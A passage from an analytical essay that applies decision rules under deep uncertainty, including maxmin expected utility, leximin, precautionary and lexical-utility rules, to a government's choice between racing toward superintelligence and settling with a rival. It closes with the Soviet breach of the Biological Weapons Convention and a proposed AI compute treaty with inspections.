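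Another group of critics cares more about who sets the pace. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has drawn accusations of regulatory capture, the shaping of rules to suit the companies they are meant to restrain. A limit on new models could, for example, stop challengers from overtaking the leading companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but objects to letting the company that is winning it design the restraints. In a companion post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf adds that bank supervisors, Amodei's model for the outside evaluators, are effective only because governments can punish banks. Karpf's worst case is a race that continues under weak rules, and a foreign rival has little part in it.

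### Steering by adding priors

None of these people proposes maxmin expected utility, but their arguments would work as moves within it. Suppose that a government uses the rule and adds any prior for which an adviser can make a case. If it adds a prior P, the value of an option f becomes

V_new(f) = min(V_old(f), E_P[u(f)]).

Since the value can never rise, an adviser who favours one option can help it only by finding a prior that hurts the other.

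An adviser who favours settlement can add a prior that raises the risk of racing, while keeping the risk of settlement within the range already admitted. One who favours racing can do the same with the two risks swapped.

| Prior added | Racing | Settlement | Rule selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 64 | Racing |
| Settlement's adviser: p = 40% | 60 | 64 | Settlement |
| Racing's adviser: q = 30% | 60 | 56 | Racing |
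| Settlement's adviser: p = 50% | 50 | 56 | Settlement |
| Racing's adviser: q = 40% | 50 | 48 | Racing |
| Settlement's adviser: p = 100% | 0 | 48 | Settlement |
| Racing's adviser: q = 100% | 0 | 0 | Neither |

Either adviser can win by claiming a high enough risk, unless the other has already claimed a risk of 100%. The adviser for settlement needs a p above 20% plus four fifths of the highest q. The adviser for racing needs a q above 1.25 times the highest p, minus 25 percentage points. The second requirement is easier to meet because a won race is worth more than an honoured settlement. For example, if the adviser for settlement claims a p of 40%, the adviser for racing needs only a q above 25%.

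The last adviser to speak has an advantage only in knowing which number to beat, since the result depends only on the highest p and the highest q in the final set. Neither adviser has to lie to raise a number. Amodei's swarm is an honest reason to admit a higher p, and his older argument that nobody could enforce a deal is an honest reason to admit a higher q. If the government hears many such arguments and rejects none, it ends up with the same tie as under maximin.

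Advisers can also argue for removing priors, which can raise an option's value but never lower it. If Amodei convinced the government that careful development keeps p at 10% or less, racing would be worth at least 90, more than even an unbreakable settlement. Lifland's objection would bring back the higher values of p. Bauschard's argument would help settlement by removing some of the worst priors about a Chinese lead.

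The unanimity rule can be steered in a different way, because adding a prior can remove a ranking but never create one. A prior with a low estimate of the risk can remove a ranking as well as one with a high estimate. The safety tests described earlier cut the risk of racing by a third and lower the value of a won race from 100 to 99, and they improved racing under every prior in the set. An opponent of the tests could add a prior that puts p at 2%, under which racing is worth 98 without them and 97.7 with them. The ranking would disappear, and under Bewley's inertia a government already racing without tests would continue to do so. The new prior would not affect the result under maxmin expected utility, which would still favor the tests.

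### Steering by the scope of the decision

An adviser can also change the verdict, without changing any estimate, by choosing whether to judge one action or a whole series. Precautionary principles usually apply when a harm is likely and severe enough, but they don't specify which of the two to judge. The philosopher Johanna Thoma shows in *Time for Caution* why this matters when small risks add up. Each action may be too safe to call for precaution even when the series calls for it. No single action clearly crosses the threshold either, because the threshold is vague and one more action hardly seems to make a difference.

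In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh applies the argument to AI. Building one slightly better model adds little risk and offers real benefits, so the precautionary principle is likely to favour it. But if the principle is applied to all such decisions together, it would probably recommend caution. This applies to both sudden disasters and gradual ones, in which AI weakens many connected systems until a shock brings them down, much as banks ran down cash reserves before a financial crisis. The government cannot follow the recommendations for every scope, because they conflict. Vredenburgh expects politicians to choose a short horizon, as they have with climate change.

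Suppose each new model has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe if all the earlier ones were safe. The chance that 100 models cause one is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%. With a plausibility threshold of 2%, the government would ignore the danger if it assessed each model separately, but not if it assessed all 100 together.

The risk assigned to a treaty also depends on the number of years counted. If the chance that betrayal ends in catastrophe is 1% a year, it is about 18% over twenty years. The table applies maximin with the 2% threshold and keeps the good outcomes at 100 and 80.

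| | Treaty judged one year at a time (1%) | Treaty judged over twenty years (18%) |
|---|---|---|
| One model at a time (0.5%) | Racing | Racing |
| 100 models together (39%) | Settlement | Tie |

Even if they accept the same risk figures, an adviser who favors racing will want to judge AI models one at a time, while an adviser who favors settling with rivals will want to judge the models together and the treaty year by year.

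Whoever chooses the period can influence which option comes out ahead, even under the seemingly fair rule that both be judged over the same period. Suppose developers release five models a year, the risks stay as above, and the government calculates expected values from those risks. Over ten years, racing is worth 78 and settlement 72. Over twenty, racing falls to 61 and settlement to 65. Settlement overtakes racing at about fifteen years.

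The pacing proposals differ in scope as well. Anthropic's 14-day wait applies to each model separately, so a developer could observe it a hundred times while the total risk kept growing. The kind of capability limit OpenAI wants handles this better, because many small improvements eventually reach it. But the limit is supposed to rise over time, and each small rise could look harmless. A fixed budget for the total risk would be stricter. To keep the risk from 100 models below 5%, each could carry a risk of only about 0.05%, a tenth of the figure above.

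### Safeguards for building the set

One safeguard is to fix the set before anyone compares the options. A panel could write down the ranges for p and q, and only then would the government calculate the value of racing and of settling. An adviser who did not know the highest admitted p would not know how large a q to argue for. The panel would still know that a higher p makes racing look worse, so its members, or whoever appoints them, could steer the result. The government would also have to reopen the set when important evidence arrived, and whoever decides when to do that has some power over the verdict, since a review just after an AI accident may go differently from one just after a spying scandal.

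A second safeguard is to hold both dangers to the same standard of evidence. Amodei supports the fear of misalignment with recorded incidents, while Bauschard complains that Amodei only asserts the danger of a Chinese lead. Even a shared standard can favour one side, because an AI system that misbehaves often leaves logs, whereas a successful secret project leaves no public record. If recorded incidents were required, the danger of racing would qualify but the danger of betrayal might not. Both would qualify if a credible mechanism were enough.

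The same safeguard could require anyone who proposes a prior to give both numbers and explain how they are related. In the escalation, settlement's adviser raised p and left q alone. But if AI is hard to align, q should rise as well. Suppose q is always two thirds of p, which fits the upper limits of 30% for p and 20% for q. When p is 40%, q is almost 27%, and racing still leads by 60 to 58.7. Settlement would overtake racing only once p passed about 43%, instead of 36%. An adviser could still dispute the two-thirds ratio, which depends on how likely the rival is to cheat.

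The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed a method that puts a price on implausible priors instead of banning them. The government starts with a best guess, Q, and values an option by

V(f) = min over all priors P of (E_P[u(f)] + θ × D(P, Q)).

D is the relative entropy, a measure of how far P departs from Q, and θ sets how heavily departures are penalized. Suppose the best guess is 15% for p and 10% for q, and θ is 50. A prior that makes catastrophe certain gives racing an expected value of 0, but its penalty is 95 points, so it doesn't affect the result. A prior with p at 40% gives an expected value of 60 and a penalty of 9, for a total of 69. The rule selects racing because its lowest total, 66 at a p of about 57%, is higher than settlement's lowest total of 63.

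This stops the escalation, because the calculation already includes every prior with a fixed penalty, so advisers have no more to add. They can still argue about θ and Q. If θ is 25, the rule favours settlement by 50 to 45. If θ stays at 50 but the best guess for p rises from 15% to 20%, racing drops to 59 and the rule again favours settlement. Ordinary expected utility would still favour racing after that change, by 80 to 72, so here the penalty makes the choice more sensitive to the best guess. Hansen and Sargent suggest choosing θ by asking how easily the available data could distinguish the alternatives from the best guess. That works for economic models with decades of data, but there are no data on races to superintelligence.

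Brian Hill, a philosopher and decision theorist, orders sets of priors by confidence. A small set contains only the priors that the decision maker can't rule out with modest confidence. The larger sets around it exclude fewer priors, so the decision maker can be more confident that they include the truth. The higher the stakes, the larger the set the decision maker should use.

| Set | Highest p | Highest q | Racing | Settlement |
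|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20% | 12% | 80 | 70.4 |
| Medium | 30% | 20% | 70 | 64 |
| Large | 45% | 25% | 55 | 60 |

Racing wins with the small and medium sets, and settlement wins with the large one. Hill's approach prevents weakly supported estimates from controlling everyday decisions, since they appear only in the larger sets. But the choice between racing and settling has about the highest stakes possible, so it calls for the largest set, where such estimates have the most influence. The government also has to decide how much confidence these stakes require. If it requires complete confidence, the set contains every prior and the options tie at 0.

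### Whether a single probability is harder to steer

A government could use one probability for each danger instead of a set, as Phillips-Robins recommends. With p at 15% and q at 10%, racing is worth 85 and settlement 72. An adviser who favors settlement would have to raise p above 28% to change the choice. If the adviser offered a new estimate of 40%, the government would have to give it more than half the weight in an average with the old 15%. A single probability is therefore much harder to steer with one extreme opinion than a set is.

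It is also less exposed to Thoma's problem. A government that has one prior and counts how each model affects everything that follows cannot approve all 100 models one by one while rejecting the series. The government can still reach different verdicts over ten years and over twenty, because the fifteen-year switch above occurs even with a single probability for each danger.

Other ways of steering the result work just as well with a single probability. An analyst can choose whose estimate to use, and the published averages and medians run from about 0.1% to 50%. Roussel and colleagues could have justified 5% about as easily as 15%. An analyst can also change the values assigned to the outcomes. Drexler's arithmetic could support raising the value of an honoured settlement from 80 to 95. Settlement would then lead by 85.5 to 85 with single probabilities, and by 76 to 70 under maxmin expected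 utility with the original ranges.

Choices like these are also easier to miss when the analysis uses a single probability, because its whole justification may be in a footnote. A set of probabilities at least shows that experts disagree. With either method, the government could publish the risk at which its verdict would change. For racing, that threshold is 28% if the government uses single probabilities and puts q at 10%, and 36% if it uses maxmin expected utility and includes values of q up to 20%. Lifland and Amodei could then argue about whether the risk of a carefully paced race is above that threshold.

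## Tie-breaking rules tried on the same choice

A government whose worst-case rule ends in a tie could turn to a tie-breaker, a further rule that chooses between the tied options. Theorists have proposed several, and they disagree about racing and settling. (Minimax regret, which looks at how far each option could fall short of the best one available, is a replacement for maximin with verdicts of its own.)

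### The next-worst outcome

Leximin, short for lexicographic maximin, compares the options' worst outcomes first, then their second-worst if those are equal, and so on until two differ. In the standard example, racing can lead to an outcome worth 0 or 100, and settlement to one worth 0 or 80. The worst outcomes tie at 0, so leximin picks racing because 100 is higher than 80.

That verdict is hardly cautious, because each option has only two outcomes, so the next-worst is also the best. Suppose a state gets 30 if it loses the race to a rival that keeps control of its own AI, and 40 if it settles and survives a betrayal. Racing can now end at 0, 30 or 100, and settlement at 0, 40 or 80. Leximin compares 30 with 40 and picks settlement.

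Unlike maximin, leximin can at least take account of how good an honoured settlement is. But much of its appeal comes from debates about fairness, where it means helping the worst-off person first and then the next. That appeal doesn't carry over to uncertainty, because the second-worst-off person has a claim of their own, whereas a second-worst outcome that never happens harms nobody. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, similarly insisted that maximin as a standard of fairness and maximin as a rule for uncertain choices are "two very different things".

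The main problem with leximin is that its verdict is easy to change. It would pick racing if a survivable betrayal were worth 29 instead of 40. A betrayed state may already have received some of the shared benefits, but it also slowed down while the cheating state did not, so it could be further behind than the loser of a close race. Advisers can also change the verdict by adding outcomes. One could point out that a race might start a survivable war, worth 10, and another that a collapsing treaty might start a worse one, worth 5. Each outcome need only be possible, so adding outcomes is even easier than arguing over priors.

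Barberà and Jackson (1988), in *Maximin, leximin, and the protective criterion*, compare both rules with a third, the protective criterion. It ignores every situation in which two options do equally well and compares their worst outcomes in the remaining situations. Applying it requires specifying when each option fails, which the table below does for a state that would win an open race.

| Situation | Racing | Settlement |
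|---|---|---|
| AI is hard to align, rival cheats | 0 | 0 |
| AI is hard to align, rival complies | 0 | 80 |
| AI is easy to align, rival cheats | 100 | 40 |
| AI is easy to align, rival complies | 100 | 80 |

The first row drops out because both options end in catastrophe there. In the other three, the worst outcome is 0 for racing and 40 for settlement, so the protective criterion picks settlement.

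The verdict assumes that a cheat's project is safe when AI is easy to align. If a hidden project is careless enough to end in catastrophe anyway, the 40 in the third row becomes 0. Racing then fails in the second row and settlement in the third, so the protective criterion doesn't break the tie. Leximin, applied row by row, would pick racing, because each option has two zeros and racing's 100 beats settlement's 80. But if an adviser split the second row according to whether the rival complies willingly or under pressure, racing would have three zeros to settlement's two, and leximin would pick settlement. Splitting a row doesn't change the protective criterion's result, which depends on whether settling could end in catastrophe in a world where racing would have been safe.

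### The best outcome

An optimist would break the tie by comparing the best outcomes, and would pick racing by 100 to 80. Used on its own, this rule is called maximax. A compromise between optimism and pessimism also favors racing. If a government puts a weight w on each option's best outcome and the remaining weight on its worst, racing scores 100w and settlement scores 80w, so racing wins for any w above zero.

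In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein defends a more careful version: if two options have roughly equal downsides and one has an immeasurably better upside, regulators should choose that one. Racing and settling have roughly equal downsides, but racing's upside is probably not immeasurably better, since its best outcome is worth 100 and an honoured settlement is worth 80. Drexler's arithmetic would narrow that gap. The plain best-outcome rule doesn't require a large gap, so it would pick racing even if an honoured settlement were worth 99.9.

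In *Thin Rationality Review*, Gersen and Vermeule (2016) argue that when officials have no sound basis for probabilities, maximin, the cautious rule, is no more or less rational than maximax or any weighted average of the two. Their example is the US Secretary of the Interior's decision on whether to list the flat-tailed horned lizard as threatened, when nobody had reliable data on how many lizards there were. The Secretary could not justify either answer over the other, but had a good reason to give one because the law required a decision. Gersen and Vermeule call this a "rationally arbitrary" choice and think courts should accept it, because a court that demanded a better reason could strike down any decision the agency made or push it into inventing reasons.

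Phillips-Robins replies that rules of thumb such as precaution are as prone to human bias as probability estimates are. Apart from that objection, an arbitrary choice works better for listing a lizard than for settling with a rival over AI, because one official can list a lizard but a settlement needs at least two governments. If each of two rivals tossed a coin, both would choose to settle only a quarter of the time.

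### The lowest chance of catastrophe

A cautious government might prefer whichever option is less likely to end in catastrophe. In the standard example, the highest probability of catastrophe in the set of priors is 30% for racing and 20% for settlement, so a government comparing these upper limits would settle. If it used maxmin expected utility with the same priors, it would race.

This tie-breaker fits the reason for looking at worst cases, and it doesn't require anyone to put a value on winning. But it does require probabilities, and a government that can compare 20% with 30% knows more than maximin assumes. The upper limits also make the difference look clearer than it is, because both lower limits are 5% and racing is more dangerous in only about 70% of the allowed combinations of p and q.

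The philosopher Martin Peterson thinks that rules of this kind are flawed even when the comparison is clear. In *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006), he proves that they conflict with other reasonable demands on a decision. Under his mildest version of the rule, people should prefer the option less likely to end in a fatal outcome if the fatal outcomes are equally bad, neither is negligibly unlikely, and the difference in likelihood is large enough. One of the demands this version conflicts with is that people should accept some trade-offs between the chance of disaster and the chance of ordinary benefits.

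Two plans for developing AI, with invented numbers, show the conflict.

| | Catastrophe (0) | Lost race (30) | Won race (100) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10% | 60% | 30% | 48 |
| Plan B | 25% | 10% | 65% | 68 |

If the gap between 10% and 25% is large enough to trigger the rule, the government must reject plan B. It may choose plan B for the much better chance of winning only if it accepts trade-offs of this size.

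Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, answers that this is no surprise. Defenders of precaution hold that ordinary benefits cannot make up for a catastrophe, so they have already rejected the trade-off condition. Boyer-Kassem also objects that Peterson's rule counts only the single most likely fatal outcome of each option. For example, a leaking nuclear plant might have two possible repair plans. With illustrative numbers, one plan kills the repair team in a single situation with a probability of 20%, and the other kills them in eight situations with a probability of about 6% each. The second plan is more than twice as deadly overall, but Peterson's rule favors it because 6% is less than 20%. An adviser could use the same flaw to justify racing by dividing its 30% risk into three separate disasters of 10% each, which would make it look smaller than settlement's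 20%.

Peterson (2017), in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, defended the result and suggested extending it to outcomes whose values people cannot compare. Boyer-Kassem doubted that anyone could do this. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, extended the result by dropping the assumptions that the decision maker can rank every pair of options and can say which of any two events is more likely. Stewart assumes only that the decision maker finds at least one option acceptable in any set.

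Stewart proves two results. The first concerns a rule that also treats two options as equally acceptable when they are equally likely to end in catastrophe. Suppose one option has a 15% chance of extinction and a 5% chance of permanent tyranny, and the other reverses those figures. Both have a 20% chance of catastrophe, so the rule accepts both. But a government that thinks extinction is worse, and wants the worse disaster to be less likely, will accept only the second option. Stewart acknowledges that a defender of precaution can avoid this result by giving up the claim about equal chances.

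The second result is harder to avoid because it shows that Peterson's mildest rule conflicts with accepting even one trade like plan B. Boyer-Kassem's objection that Peterson assumed too much about comparing values is therefore much weaker. A defender can still refuse every such trade, but a government that would race at a 30% risk because 70 is greater than 64 already accepts one.

Softening the rule to allow some trade-offs creates other problems, as Stefánsson (2018) argues in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*. If small differences in catastrophic risk don't count, the rule can rank policy A above B and B above C without ranking A above C. If risks below some threshold don't count, officials cannot safely judge policies one at a time and would have to assess every policy they will ever consider together.

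Peterson would keep precaution as a guide to what officials believe. *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement* lists the principles behind this proposal, one of which is that a precautionary appraisal should consider all expert views. If a government took that to mean including every expert's estimate in its set of priors, maxmin expected utility would again value both options at 0.

### Giving catastrophe absolute priority

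The philosophers Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches accept the consequence that Boyer-Kassem points to and build a rule around it. Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, explains how it works. The rule uses two scales. On the first, an outcome scores −1 if it is a catastrophe and 0 if it is not. The second measures ordinary costs and benefits. If EU₁ and EU₂ are an option's expected values on the two scales, the government should choose B over A when

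EU₁(B) > EU₁(A), or EU₁(B) = EU₁(A) and EU₂(B) > EU₂(A).

Under this rule, the government should minimise the chance of catastrophe and consider everything else only if the chances are equal. With single probabilities of 15% for racing and 10% for settlement, the first scale gives −0.15 and −0.10, so the rule chooses settlement. With the ranges in the standard example, it also chooses settlement if the government compares upper limits. The value of an honoured settlement makes no difference, so the rule would choose settlement even if that value fell from 80 to 1.

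*Trade-offs and the precautionary principle* (Steel and Bartha, 2023) extends the model to several catastrophic risks at once. If the catastrophes are equally bad and more than one can occur, the aim is to minimise their expected number. If nothing else would matter after a catastrophe, as with extinction, the aim is still to minimise its probability.

The model keeps all the standard conditions of expected utility theory except continuity, which says that a good enough gamble can justify some chance of any outcome, however bad. Its defenders do not need to believe that avoiding catastrophe has absolute priority. They argue that when probabilities and values are too unclear for an ordinary calculation, the model is a good approximation and likely to improve decisions. Stefánsson agrees that this may often be true, and that extinction may differ in kind from anything short of it.

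He objects that the rule must draw a line somewhere. Suppose a government plans to avoid a pandemic lockdown because its experts expect the number of intensive-care patients to stay one below the level it regards as catastrophic. A fringe expert then predicts one more patient. If the government gives that prediction any weight, then under the rule no economic gain can justify avoiding the lockdown.

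The same problem arises for extinction, with probabilities in place of numbers of patients. Before the Large Hadron Collider started up in 2008, a few critics warned that it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. They were almost certainly wrong, but the model would have ruled out the experiment if their arguments raised the probability of extinction by any amount. The model's defenders could ignore negligible risks, but they would then need a threshold for what counts as negligible.

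Imagine that a government ignores risks well below 1% and counts risks well above it. A company offers it a series of faster development plans, each adding 0.01 percentage points to the chance of extinction and something to economic growth. This is where Stefánsson's trilemma applies:

- If the line is exact, one step of 0.01 points outweighs any possible gain.
- If the line is vague and no single step crosses it, each plan is better than the one before. After 300 steps the added risk is 3%, which clearly counts, so the first plan is better than the last and the preferences run in a circle.
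- If the government avoids the circle by permitting neither plan at some step near the line, it has no permissible choice.

Even when every option carries some risk of extinction, as racing and settling both do, the model chooses the one with the lower risk, however small the difference. The gap between 20% and 30% is large enough to take seriously, but an adviser who raised the highest q from 20% to 31% would reverse the model's choice, and no benefit of settling could change it back.

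### Expected value first, worst case second

The philosopher Isaac Levi put the steps in the opposite order. His rule first keeps every option that has the highest expected value under at least one admitted prior. It then compares worst cases among the options that remain.

Racing and settlement both pass the first step, since each is better under some of the admitted priors. If the second step compares worst outcomes, the tie remains because both have a worst outcome of 0. Stewart discusses a version whose second step is maxmin expected utility, which favors racing by 70 to 64.

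The first step is more useful when there are other options. Suppose a third policy guaranteed an outcome worth 10 and ruled out catastrophe. Maximin would choose it because its worst outcome is worth 10 rather than 0, and lexical utilities would favour it because it has no chance of catastrophe. Levi's rule would discard it because racing is worth at least 70 under every admitted prior. Stewart suggests that Levi's order will appeal to people who already favour expected utility, and the reverse order to strong supporters of precaution.

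A chair also cannot change which options survive the first step by presenting them in a different order or having officials compare them in smaller groups first. But the step often eliminates very little when the set of priors is wide, so critics consider it too permissive. It is decisive only if the set is narrower. If p and q rise together, as in the first section's variation, racing is better under every prior, and the first step eliminates settlement.

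### Keeping to the default

A government that finds no reason to prefer either option could keep its current policy. Bewley's inertia rule applies this when priors disagree about which option is better, and a government could also use it to break a tie under maximin. Keeping the current policy avoids the cost of switching and stops policy from reversing every time an estimate moves by a few points.

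The verdict then depends on which option counts as the default. Companies and governments are already racing, which suggests that racing is the default and settlement needs the justification. Many supporters of precaution treat restraint as the default instead. *Science for Pandemic Preparedness* cites the 1998 Wingspread Statement, which puts the burden of proof on those who propose an activity. Under that rule, developers would have to show that building superintelligence is safe, and the default would be to hold back until they did.

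"The status quo" could mean today's AI systems, which a settlement would roughly preserve, or today's rate of progress, which it would end. Restraint also differs from a settlement, because a state can hold back alone while its rival races. Someone who proposes a treaty, like someone who proposes racing, is proposing an activity that might end in disaster. If each side must prove its option safe, neither can, so the decision falls to whoever chose the default.

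Sunstein (2008), in *Precautions & nature*, recognises the appeal of leaving things alone, since people often have good reason to fear the side effects of change. But keeping an existing policy of racing would still change the world quickly.

### Asking which choice can be undone

Reversibility gives a better reason for choosing a default, and a tie-breaker based on it favors settlement. A government that settles can leave the agreement and resume racing, though it may have lost ground. If it races instead, it can try to settle later, but only until someone builds a superintelligence that nobody can control.

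Racing also makes a later settlement harder because researchers can't unlearn the better algorithms they find. At the rate of algorithmic progress Scher and colleagues cite, after two more years of racing a secret project could reach the same level of ability with a ninth of the computing power needed now.

But betrayal may be irreversible too. The option to leave a settlement is valuable only if the betrayed state discovers the cheating while it can still catch up. Once its rival has a decisive lead, it can no more undo its choice than a state that has lost control of its own AI. The tie-breaker therefore picks settlement only if the state would discover cheating in time.

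Flexibility is also worth less than it first appears. Suppose two years of research would show whether racing carries a 5% risk or a 30% risk, with an even chance of each, and settlement carries a 10% risk if it continues. A government that settles first can race after good news and stay settled after bad news. Suppose also that there is no risk of betrayal during the two years, and that waiting cuts the value of a won race from 100 to 90. A late race after good news is worth 85.5, and the settlement after bad news is worth 72, for an average of about 79. Flexibility therefore adds almost 7 points to the 72 that the settlement would be worth without the chance to switch, but racing at once is worth 82.5. Settling first would win only if waiting lowered the value of a won race by no more than about 2 points.

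A tie-breaker based only on which choice can be undone ignores the downsides of delay, which exist in ordinary regulation too. Sunstein notes that officials usually cannot calculate whether waiting is worthwhile, because they lack the information they would be waiting for.

### Choosing a tie-breaker before seeing its verdict

| Tie-breaker | Verdict | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Leximin, two outcomes each | Racing | A won race being worth more than an honoured settlement |
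| Leximin, with middle outcomes of 30 and 40 | Settlement | A survivable betrayal being better than a lost race |
| Protective criterion | Settlement or a tie | Whether settling can end in catastrophe where racing would be safe |
| Best outcome | Racing | A won race being worth more than an honoured settlement |
| Lowest chance of catastrophe, including lexical utilities | Settlement | Comparing the upper limits of 20% and 30% |
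| Levi's rule, with worst outcomes second | Tie | Both options being best under some prior |
| Levi's rule, with maxmin expected utility second | Racing | The highest admitted values of p and q |
| Default | Either | Whether the default is the race or restraint |
| Reversibility | Settlement | Cheating coming to light in time |

Anyone who already prefers racing or settling can find a respectable tie-breaking rule that selects it. To avoid choosing a rule to fit its preference, a government would need to justify the rule without referring to racing or settling.

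Formal conditions give some reasons for choosing a rule, but they do not settle the choice between caution and optimism, because anyone who accepts a condition that expresses risk aversion or pessimism has already chosen to be cautious. One of Barberà and Jackson's conditions for their three cautious rules expresses aversion to risk. Naeve (2000), in *Maximax, leximax, and the demanding criterion*, replaces that condition with its opposite and obtains three optimistic rules that mirror the cautious ones. Maskin, in *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, introduces a condition called "weak pessimism".

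A government that uses maximin ignores every good outcome in the first step, so it would be odd to let the best one break the tie. That gives it a reason to reject the best-outcome rule. It could also reject any rule whose recommendation changes when someone describes the same situations in more detail, which counts against Peterson's rule and leximin applied row by row. If it turned to maximin because it had no usable probabilities, it cannot use a tie-breaker that compares a 20% chance with a 30% chance.

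A government can also test these rules on past decisions, because it has less at stake in them. A government attracted to lexical utilities should ask whether it would have stopped the Large Hadron Collider over a tiny chance of extinction. One that favours keeping the status quo should ask whether it would have kept Germany's reactors running only because they were already running. If it would make an exception in those cases, it needs to explain why AI is not also an exception.

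The protective criterion does best on these tests. It is cautious, needs no probabilities and gives the same answer however finely someone divides the situations. It favours settlement if a cheat's project would be catastrophic only in situations where an open race would be too. Otherwise it may not break the tie. Whether that condition holds depends on what a cheat could build in secret, which the terms of a settlement can change.

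## Arms agreements and inspections: changing the options instead of the rule

How much a country that cheats on an arms agreement can build in secret depends on what outsiders can see, and under the Biological Weapons Convention they could see almost nothing. The treaty, which took effect in March 1975, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling germ weapons, but it has no inspections. The Soviet Union joined and used its membership as cover while it ran the largest germ-weapons programme any country has ever had.

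### A treaty that nobody could check

Britain's draft of the treaty banned research on germ weapons and provided for checks on compliance. The United States and the Soviet Union deleted both parts when they negotiated the final text, according to slides from a University of Maryland (2013) presentation on the Soviet programme. The United States had renounced its own germ weapons in 1969. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the Soviet decision to build a new programme to between 1969 and 1971, before Moscow signed the treaty. When the Soviet Union ratified the treaty in 1975, it declared that it had no such weapons.

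Zilinskas gives several reasons for the decision. Biologists who wanted money for genetic engineering had learned that the leadership was more willing to pay for weapons than for medicines. Many officials did not believe that the Americans had stopped. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012) explains that an American deception campaign in the late 1960s, which hinted at a secret US programme, may have fed their doubts. However, no available Politburo document mentions the campaign, according to the Maryland slides. Inspections could have changed the last reason, which was that the leadership thought it could probably keep the programme secret.

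Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military facilities and 47 others, many of them in Biopreparat, a network that posed as a civilian drug industry. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, put the total staff at about 70,000. By 1987 the network could have produced 200 kilograms of dried anthrax or plague bacteria a week if ordered to.

In early April 1979, someone at a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it. The machines ran for several hours and blew anthrax spores into the air. Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, give the official Soviet figures as 96 cases and 66 deaths. The true toll is unknown because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records. Officials blamed contaminated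 meat and kept independent scientists out. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running downwind from the plant to the southern edge of the city.

Western governments suspected a breach. The Carter and Reagan administrations sent six or seven formal protests but got only denials. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's main institutes, finally exposed the programme when he defected to the West in 1989. He described an effort ten times larger than American and British intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Foreign experts made their first visits in 1991, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the breach in 1992. Russia has since withdrawn the admission.

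The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspections. The United States rejected a draft inspection protocol in 2001. NTI's *Risky Business* reports that compliance and verification are again under discussion before a review conference in 2027, and UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention* lists the next round of talks for 7 to 11 December 2026.

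### What the Soviet case says about betrayal

One broken treaty isn't enough to estimate the probability of betrayal, especially when people remember it because a party broke it. But the case makes a high probability hard to rule out when there are no inspections. The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three official custodians, and it was in breach from the day the treaty took effect. A government considering an AI settlement on similar terms would have to take seriously the possibility that its rival was almost certain to cheat.

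The programme did far less harm than its size would suggest. The deaths at Sverdlovsk came from an accident, and the weapons never gave Moscow a decisive lead. Nuclear weapons explain much of this. The treaty did not restrict them, so the United States could still have retaliated with them after a germ attack. Some Soviet officials argued that a country with a growing nuclear arsenal did not need germ weapons. Zilinskas thinks one likely use for germ weapons was to infect the survivors of a nuclear war.

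Nuclear deterrence might not protect a country whose rival breaks an AI agreement. Scher and colleagues list AI that undermines nuclear deterrence among the dangers they want to prevent. Deterrence also works only against someone who is deciding whether to attack, so it would not stop a state from losing control of a system it had built in secret and believed to be safe.

Sverdlovsk is therefore a better guide to AI than the stockpiles. Carelessness at a hidden project hurt people, after workers had complained about clogged filters and neglected maintenance. Secrecy may have made those complaints easier to ignore, though Dhawan and colleagues count 70 reported laboratory leaks between 1901 and 2024, including some in open societies. The big difference is that most of the infected people lived or worked within four kilometres of the plant, whereas an uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten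 everyone.

The betrayed side also still had time to respond when it learned the scale of the programme, 17 years after the signing. In the AI race, where the nearest Chinese company may be six months behind, discovering a violation even two years after signing could be too late.

### What a treaty with inspections would cover

Checking compliance is a central part of the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. The treaty limits how much computation anyone may use to train an AI system, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. No training run may exceed 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than it took to train models near the frontier in August 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who would be physically present. Smaller runs are free of oversight. Further training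 of models that existed before the treaty may not exceed 10²³ FLOP.

To enforce these limits, inspectors need to know where the chips are. Each country would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips to a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The country would update its list of chips every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. A cluster just under the 16-chip threshold could do 10²² FLOP in about a week, so it would need about two years to reach 10²⁴.

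The draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or make cheating harder to detect. If a country breaks the rules, the others would first use diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project, for example by disabling its chips.

| Route to betrayal | Main safeguard | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Banned training at a declared site | Inspectors who check the code and the use of the chips | A banned run disguised as permitted work |
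| A hidden data centre | Sales records, power use, intelligence and surprise inspections | Chips that disappeared before tracking began |
| Many small clusters | A ban on linking them into a large one | Links that nobody detects |
| Secret research | Interviews, whistleblowers and a list of approved techniques | A small team that nobody reports |
| An open breach | Sanctions, then action against the chips | A developer that finishes before others act |
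| A country outside the treaty | Export controls and pressure to join | Smuggled or home-made chips |
| A new kind of AI that needs few chips | The research ban | Most of the danger, since watching chips would no longer help |

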